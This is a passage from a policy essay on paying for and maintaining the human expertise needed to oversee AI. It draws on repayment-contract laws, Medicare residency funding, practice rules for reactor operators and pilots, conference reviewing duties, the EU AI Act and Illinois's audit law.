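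Hoffman and Burks reported in 2017 that American courts had generally allowed repayment contracts on the ground that they encourage training. Some states have since passed laws restricting them. California's AB 692 bans most contracts signed since 1 January 2026 that make a worker owe money for leaving a job. Workers can sue for their losses or $5,000, whichever is greater. New York passed a similar law, the Trapped at Work Act, in December 2025 but later postponed its start until December 2026.

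AB 692 still lets an employer reclaim tuition fees for a qualification that is useful elsewhere and that the worker's current job does not require. The debt has to shrink in proportion to the time worked, and the employer cannot claim it from a worker it dismisses, unless the dismissal is for misconduct. The law also exempts state-approved apprenticeships and some signing bonuses.

These exceptions address much of the criticism, but they suit courses better than the supervised practice that overseers need. A California insurer could reclaim the fees for an optional diploma in risk management, but not the cost of a senior underwriter's time reviewing a junior's files, unless it set up an approved apprenticeship. Requiring approval might be good if it brought outside checks on the training, but it could also lead firms to spend more on courses and less on practice.

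State law still mostly governs non-compete clauses. California has refused to enforce them since the nineteenth century. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, issued a nationwide ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. In most cases, a California employer that trains an overseer can now rely on neither a non-compete clause nor a repayment contract. Researchers could check whether employers there train less after 2026 than similar employers in states that still allow repayment contracts.

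### Proposals to pay for junior jobs

Scott Wallsten, an economist who runs an American think tank, no longer hires research assistants, because AI can clean data and write code in minutes. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Preserving the Bottom Rung*, he accepts that this choice will leave society worse off and that he has no reason to act differently. He would like new apprenticeships that teach people to question AI's answers, but admits that he does not know how to create them. Others have more specific ideas, most of which resemble policies already tried.

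In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares the old system to a hidden subsidy. He argues that the real purpose of a first-year associate's work was to produce a future partner. The documents associates wrote often had to be redone, but they helped offset the cost of training. If AI has removed that offset, the most direct replacement is a public payment for each junior a firm hires, as in France.

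The size of the payment needed depends on what the juniors' work was worth. If partners really did redo most of it, firms were already bearing nearly the whole cost of training, so they have lost little to AI and a small bonus would make up for it. If clients paid for the work at the hourly rates Garicano describes, a bonus on the French scale would be far too small.

Harker also suspects that higher interest rates explain much of the fall in junior hiring. If so, a temporary bonus could help juniors until rates fall, but if AI has permanently taken over their work, firms would need the money every year. France introduced its bonus in response to a recession, then found it expensive to keep and slow to withdraw.

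An American paper by Lipson, described by Work Shift, cites France as a model for expanding apprenticeships. The paper distinguishes four problems: young people lack skills, they are badly matched to jobs, there are too few jobs, or juniors cost more than they produce. It recommends apprenticeships mainly for the first. But the French bonus addressed the last by making juniors cheaper to employ. An American programme that copied the training centres and councils without the bonus would probably get a much smaller response.

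Other proposals would share training between firms. RealClearEducation's *Apprenticeship Can Solve The U.S. Economy’s Entry-Level Worker Paradox* (2026) accepts that a single company struggles to justify training workers when it can poach them, and recommends intermediaries that set up apprenticeships for employers. Some of these are "hire-train-deploy" companies, which employ beginners, train them and lend them to clients. An intermediary can spread the cost of a curriculum over many small firms, but rivals can still hire its graduates, so it needs another way to recover its money. The closest evidence comes from the trucking contracts and from temporary-help agencies, which recover the cost of short courses through client fees. Smoothstack, a company that trains programmers and places them with clients, has faced lawsuits over the sums it demanded from people who left early. In California,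 such a company would now have to charge clients more, get its training approved as an apprenticeship, or teach less.

In *The Broken Job Ladder*, Zhang (2026) proposes that universities train juniors through short "micro-residencies", in which students practise making decisions while doing work that is immediately useful to a firm. In Zhang's model, firms that can use AI hire too few juniors, partly because of poaching and partly because managers care too little about the years in which a junior becomes valuable.

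Managers who ignore the future would see little value in a repayment contract, which pays off only later. A bonus paid in the year of hiring avoids this problem, and French firms responded strongly to one. Zhang's residencies most resemble the French apprenticeships for university students, but without the public money. That makes them cheap but also fragile, because AI can increasingly do projects that are immediately useful to a firm and simple enough for a student. Zhang also writes that judgment comes from thousands of supervised decisions over years, which are hard to fit into a short residency. A residency might work well for selecting and preparing juniors, but someone would still have to pay for the years of supervised training that follow.

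Congress has so far shown more interest in measuring AI's effect on jobs than in subsidizing training. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI and jobs they left unfilled because of it, but would not pay for any training. The reports could help a government decide where to offer a subsidy, but companies hoping to qualify would have a reason to blame AI for layoffs and unfilled jobs it did not cause.

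In *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, Sperling and Waldman (2026) also want the federal government to act on the shortage of entry-level jobs. The journal *Democracy* files the article under national service. A national service programme pays young people to work for charities and public bodies, so it doesn't depend on whether private firms want juniors. Of the three evaluated policies, the French bonus is the most similar, though not a close match. It also covered most of a young person's pay, but the young people worked in the firms whose work they were learning. A year at a charity could give a graduate experience and an income, but it would teach insurance underwriting only if an insurer, or a public body that does similar work, supplied the files and the time of someone who can already judge them.

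## Histories of professions with public funding or required practice

Levies, bonuses and quotas push employers to train people but let them decide most of the details. In some professions, governments go further. The United States pays hospitals to train doctors in supervised jobs, and it bars reactor operators and airline pilots from working if they have not practised recently. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, requires people who submit papers to review other submissions. Lawmakers have so far included little of this in their rules about AI.

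### Who pays to train American doctors

After medical school, American doctors spend at least three years as residents, treating patients under the supervision of experienced doctors. This is general training, so Becker would have expected residents to pay for it by accepting low wages. To some extent they do, since they earn a fraction of what they will earn later. Most could not get a licence to practise independently without completing a residency.

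But the federal government also pays hospitals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Graduate Medical Education* (2025), federal programmes provide about $29 billion a year, including $21.2 billion from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, a Senate committee described the programme's support for training as a stopgap until communities found another way to pay.

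Medicare makes two kinds of payment. The direct payment, worth $6.1 billion in 2023, goes towards the salaries of residents and their supervisors. For each hospital it is roughly

amount per resident × number of residents × Medicare's share of patient days

The indirect payment, worth $15.0 billion, compensates hospitals for the higher cost of treating patients where residents work more slowly and order extra tests. It raises what Medicare pays for each inpatient stay by

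1.35 × ((1 + r)^0.405 − 1)

where r is the number of residents per bed. A hospital with one resident for every two beds gets 24% more.

Employers of overseers have a similar cost. An insurer loses time when a junior works through a file that AI could score in seconds, and a levy that pays only for courses does not cover that time. But the cost of slow work is hard to measure. In 2010 the commission that advises Congress on Medicare found that higher patient care costs could justify only 40% to 45% of the indirect payments, according to *Eliminating Residents Increases the Cost of Care*. If that was still true in 2023, hospitals received $8 billion to $9 billion more than those costs justified.

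### What the 1997 cap did

Medicare originally paid for every resident a hospital added. In 1997 medical organisations warned that the country would soon have far too many doctors, and Congress responded by capping the number of residents Medicare would fund at each hospital, usually at its 1996 level. The predicted surplus never came. Mansell and Schwartzman (2026), in *More doctors where they're needed*, trace the fear of a surplus to a federal panel in the early 1980s. They write for the Niskanen Center, a think tank that wants Congress to change how Medicare pays for training.

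A hospital at its cap kept its existing subsidy but received nothing for an extra resident, so the cap gives some evidence of what hospitals do when growth is no longer subsidized. *US residency training before and after the 1997 Balanced Budget Act* (Salsberg and colleagues, 2008) provides the figures for 1997 to 2007. The 2020 figure comes from *Physician Workforce* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, and the last figure comes from the Congressional Research Service.

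| Academic year | Residents in training |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 98,143 |
| 2002 | 98,258 |
| 2007 | 106,012 |
| 2019–20 | about 145,000 |
| 2023–24 | about 158,000 |

Growth stopped for five years and then resumed. The cap may have caused the pause, but no similar hospitals were exempt from it to allow a comparison. Medical schools had also stopped expanding, so growth might have slowed without the cap. The later figures probably overstate the recovery, because a separate system of training programmes for osteopathic doctors had merged into the main one by 2020.

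Medicare paid for some of the growth. A hospital that had never trained residents could start a programme and get a cap based on the programme's size after a few years. The cap therefore slowed spending at established teaching hospitals but set no limit on the national total.

### Whether hospitals would train without the money

In 2018, 70% of teaching hospitals trained more residents than Medicare funded, according to GAO. Medicare made no direct payment for about 17% of residents and no indirect payment for 19%. Hospitals paid for most of these residents themselves, largely with income from treating patients. They keep some extra residents as a reserve, because they lose money when a funded post is empty while a resident trains elsewhere. But hospitals would probably not train thousands of unfunded residents unless they gained something from them.

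The gain comes mainly from residents' work. In 2010, one more internal medicine resident could cost a hospital $100,000 a year or bring in more than $250,000, depending on the hospital, according to an analysis by the research organisation RAND cited in *On the Looming Physician Shortage and Strategic Expansion of Graduate Medical Education*. Residents tend to be more profitable in specialties with many procedures or inpatients than in primary care. Most of the posts that hospitals have added with their own money are in subspecialties, where the work pays better.

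Hospitals, like Swiss firms with apprentices, will train people without subsidies when the trainees' work covers the cost. If AI takes over much of the work that makes residents profitable, hospitals may cut residency positions they now fund themselves.

Better evidence on the subsidy comes from the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which took 65% of the unused funded posts from hospitals below their caps and gave them to 58 hospitals, mostly in states with few medical residents or too few primary care doctors. McNamara and Hussain (2025), in *Impact of federal funding for graduate medical education on residency program size*, compared changes in the number of residents between 2007 and 2013. Each extra funded post was associated with about 0.75 more residents. Taking away unused posts had no measurable effect on this number.

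An increase of 0.75 residents per funded post suggests that about a quarter of the new money replaced what hospitals would have spent anyway. That share is far smaller than under the French bonus, probably because the law barred hospitals from using the posts for residents already enrolled and required them to use at least three-quarters of the posts to expand primary care or general surgery. At Medicare's 2018 average payment of $171,000 per resident, each additional resident would cost about $228,000 a year. But hospitals had to apply for the posts, and those that applied may already have been planning to grow.

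*Medical Residency Subsidies and Physician Shortages* (McNamara and Pineda-Torres, 2024) reduced this problem by using the order in which officials considered applications. Within the largest pool of posts, officials started with the states with the fewest medical residents per capita and ran out of posts before reaching Georgia. Whether a hospital got posts therefore depended partly on its state's rank rather than its own plans. The posts raised the number of medical residents per hospital bed by an estimated 9% and the number of primary care doctors in the surrounding counties by an estimated 5.2%.

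Those counties gained only 0.31 practising primary care doctors for each additional primary care resident. Some of these doctors may have moved there to work with the residents, so the counties kept at most about a third of the residents they trained. A county that paid for residency itself would lose most of the benefit to other places, which is a good reason for a national government to pay.

These studies show that funding additional posts creates additional training, but not how many of the more than 110,000 posts Medicare already funds would disappear if that funding ended, because Congress has never withdrawn it. Profitable posts at large hospitals would probably survive. New programmes would be harder to start, because a hospital spends an estimated $2 million to $8 million over three to seven years before its first resident arrives and Medicare begins to pay.

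### What insurers and software companies could copy

Medicare generally funds only accredited residency programmes, which must have enough teachers and patients and give residents a range of clinical experience. A fund for training AI overseers could set similar conditions, and meeting them would be harder to fake than a course certificate. For example, to get money for a junior underwriter, an insurer might have to show that it had enough senior underwriters to supervise them and enough unusual files for them to practise on.

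It would be harder to reproduce the way residency attracts trainees. Doctors accept years of low pay because they need the training for a licence, and applicants filled 96% of first-year posts in 2018. Programmers can get jobs without such a licence. Medicare also buys a lot of care from the hospitals it funds, so it can add the subsidy to payments it already makes. No single customer could do this for insurers or software companies.

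The cap also shows the risk of fixing the number of trainees based on a forecast. The surplus predicted in 1997 did not appear, and federal projections now show a shortage of 187,000 doctors in 2037, though these may be wrong too. One earlier projection showed a shortage of 20,400 primary care doctors in 2020, but only 6,400 if nurse practitioners and physician assistants did as much of the work as they could. Forecasts of the need for overseers will similarly depend on how much checking AI can take over, and AI is changing much faster than the work of nurses.

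Congress has been slow to correct its mistake. A law passed in 2020 added 1,000 funded posts and another in 2022 added 200, together only about 1% of the total. The government distributed the last of the 1,000 in November 2026 (AAMC, *CMS Announces Distribution of Last Medicare-Supported Graduate Medical Education Residency Positions*). Most hospitals in that round received only one to three posts each (Taylor, 2026, *CMS adds 200 residency slots to 99 hospitals*). A bill that would add 14,000 posts over seven years returned to Congress in July 2025 (Lubell, 2025, *Congress revives bill to add 14,000 GME slots over seven years*). A fund for overseers would need a way to change the number of places every few years without a new law.

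### Required shifts for reactor operators

American law requires a licence to operate a nuclear reactor, and operators must keep practising to use it. At a power plant, they must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter in a job that requires the licence, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. That is 56 or 60 hours, or about 11% of a full-time job. A rule like this is a practice floor, the minimum hands-on work a person must do to stay qualified.

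An operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under a licensed colleague's direction before returning. Every operator must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test, according to FindLaw, a legal information website. A 1987 amendment introduced requirements for simulator training and testing (Federal Register, 1994). Gan and Gan add that operators must practise specified abnormal events every year.

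The simulator is important because a reactor that runs smoothly gives its operators little practice with emergencies. An underwriter would have the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that an underwriter had to spend 56 hours a quarter deciding applications without AI, at half an hour each. If one in a hundred of those 112 applications contained a serious problem, the underwriter would see about one a quarter, too few for practice or testing. The insurer would have to plant errors in the applications.

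The rule is also easy to enforce in a control room, because managers know who was on shift. An insurer would have more trouble proving that an underwriter decided an application unaided, because the underwriter could consult an AI system on a phone. Supervised tests would therefore be more reliable than a count of hours.

Practice floors keep existing experts in practice, but they do not directly create new ones. An insurer could meet one for years with its current underwriters and hire no juniors. A nuclear plant cannot run without licensed operators, so it has to replace those who retire. A practice floor would make insurers replace retiring underwriters only if the law also required qualified people to make or approve certain decisions.

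All power reactor operators have to follow these rules, so there is no obvious comparison group for measuring how much the rules improve performance. The rules are a useful model for writing a practice requirement, but they are weak evidence of how much practice is enough.

### Advice to fly by hand

Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, but meeting this rule does not show how much they fly by hand in between. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, noted that pilots were making more errors when flying manually. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. Later that year a working group from government and industry recommended giving pilots more chances to practise.

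There was evidence that practice could help. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total flying experience did. The study did not assign pilots to practise, so it cannot prove that practice improved their performance. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than they retained the thinking skills that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of where they are. This result is more worrying for AI overseers than for pilots, because overseers' work depends almost entirely on thinking skills.

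In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots who used and monitored automation also stayed proficient at flying manually. The regulator was poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether they were getting the extra practice it had encouraged airlines to provide three years earlier.

A company that tells its reviewers to "stay sharp" by working without AI could easily end up in the same position. It has one advantage over an airline, because its software can record whether a reviewer entered a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. That record would show whether the reviewer followed the procedure, but not how carefully they thought about the case.

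Practice is also cheaper for an airline than for an insurer. Pilots have to be on board anyway to land the plane, so having them fly by hand for part of a trip adds little to the cost. An underwriter who works by hand takes much longer than the AI. Pilots also have a personal reason to stay competent, since they would be on the plane if something went wrong, while an underwriter's mistake hurts the insurer or its customers.

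### Making authors review papers

ICLR's reviewers assess other researchers' papers, usually without pay. For its 2025 conference, ICLR began requiring authors to review as well. This works like a levy collected in labor, because authors create work for reviewers and must do some reviewing in return.

Such a levy can keep up with AI better than a charge on payroll, which shrinks when an employer replaces juniors with AI. A reviewing duty can grow with the amount of work only if people who submit more papers have to review more. If each author owes a fixed number of reviews, the total won't rise when AI lets the same authors write twice as many papers.

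In the first year the reviewer list grew faster than submissions, leaving at least 20% fewer submissions per reviewer. The new rule probably contributed, but the conference might have recruited more reviewers anyway. A longer list also does not mean the reviews were good. Authors who review because they have to may put in less effort than volunteers, or let AI do the reviewing.

The rule did not cover area chairs, whose number grew more slowly than submissions. To keep their workload from rising, ICLR would have needed about 21% more area chairs than it had. Gan and Gan found the same pattern at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Requiring many people to do a first check is easier than finding enough experienced people to settle disagreements, and the requirement does not quickly produce more of those experienced people.

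Insurers that use AI to score applications could have a similar duty to lend an industry training scheme some of their senior underwriters' time, in proportion to the number of applications they score. This would provide the staff time that a levy on course fees does not cover. But insurers would not want rivals to see their files, and they might send the underwriters they could most easily spare. Conferences can enforce reviewing by refusing papers from authors who do not review, but an industry scheme would need the government to enforce the duty.

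### Competence under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not set a minimum amount of practice for the people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign competent people to oversee them. The Act does not specify how these people will stay competent or, as Gan and Gan point out, how anyone will check that they can manage when an automated tool is unavailable.

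The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives employers more time to train people but less reason to start now, and an extra year or two is short compared with the time it takes to become an expert.

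The duty to employ competent people could help where a firm would otherwise hire few overseers because its customers bear the harm from errors. It does less to prevent poaching, because a firm can comply by hiring an overseer from a rival.

The Act also covers only some jobs. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not factory insurance or most code review. A firm the Act covers could meet a loosely worded duty with a short course on AI. Regulators could ask for more by adapting the rules for reactor operators.

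| Rule for reactor operators | Possible rule for a health insurance underwriter |
|---|---|
| Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | A minimum number of applications decided without AI each quarter |
| Annual operating test | Annual test with planted errors, with and without AI |
| Practice of specified abnormal events | Exercises on rare conditions and faulty scores |
| 40 supervised hours after a lapse | A colleague reviews decisions until the underwriter passes the test again |

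The required number of applications would have to be based on measurements, because nobody knows how quickly an underwriter's judgment fades. If underwriters who decide 20 applications a quarter by hand find as many planted errors as those who decide 100, requiring 100 would waste time. The rules could also let firms replace practice with better simulations if their staff found as many planted errors.

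### Auditors for AI companies

Illinois will create demand for a different kind of overseer, the independent auditor, by requiring AI developers to pay for audits they might not otherwise buy. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

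But the audits start less than two years after the law's signing, while a hospital may need three to seven years just to set up a residency programme. Most of the first auditors will therefore have learned their skills elsewhere, for example at AI companies, in cybersecurity or at organisations that already test models. The demand also does not extend to other overseers, because an audit of an AI developer will not show whether an insurer's underwriters can recognise the AI's mistakes.

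The number of auditors could be small enough to make public funding cheap. If ten developers each needed 20 auditors, and training each auditor took three years at the $171,000 a year Medicare pays per resident, training all 200 would cost about $103 million. That is 0.5% of what Medicare spends on residency in a year. People who can test advanced AI may earn far more than residents, so the real cost could be several times higher, though still modest.

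Keeping auditors could be harder, because the companies they examine are also the employers most likely to want them, and may pay more than an audit firm can afford. An audit firm that expects to lose its auditors this way has less reason to train beginners. An auditor who hopes to work for a client may also be reluctant to criticise it, a problem that most firms that lose staff to poaching do not have.

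Donors, governments and AI companies have paid for much of the training for people who test AI models. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has relied mainly on philanthropy. Anthropic has paid stipends to outside researchers through a fellowship, and the British government employs model testers at its AI Security Institute, where they can learn on the job. Unlike Medicare, these funders don't have to support a fixed number of trainees each year, so the supply of training depends on their budgets and priorities.

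Company money also creates a conflict of interest. The Congressional Research Service notes a similar concern in medicine, where drug and device makers have paid for some residency training. A company that funds auditors' training could favour people who share its view of which risks matter. Illinois could avoid this by charging developers a fee and giving the money to an independent body that places trainees on audit teams, so that the companies would not choose whom to train or what to teach them.
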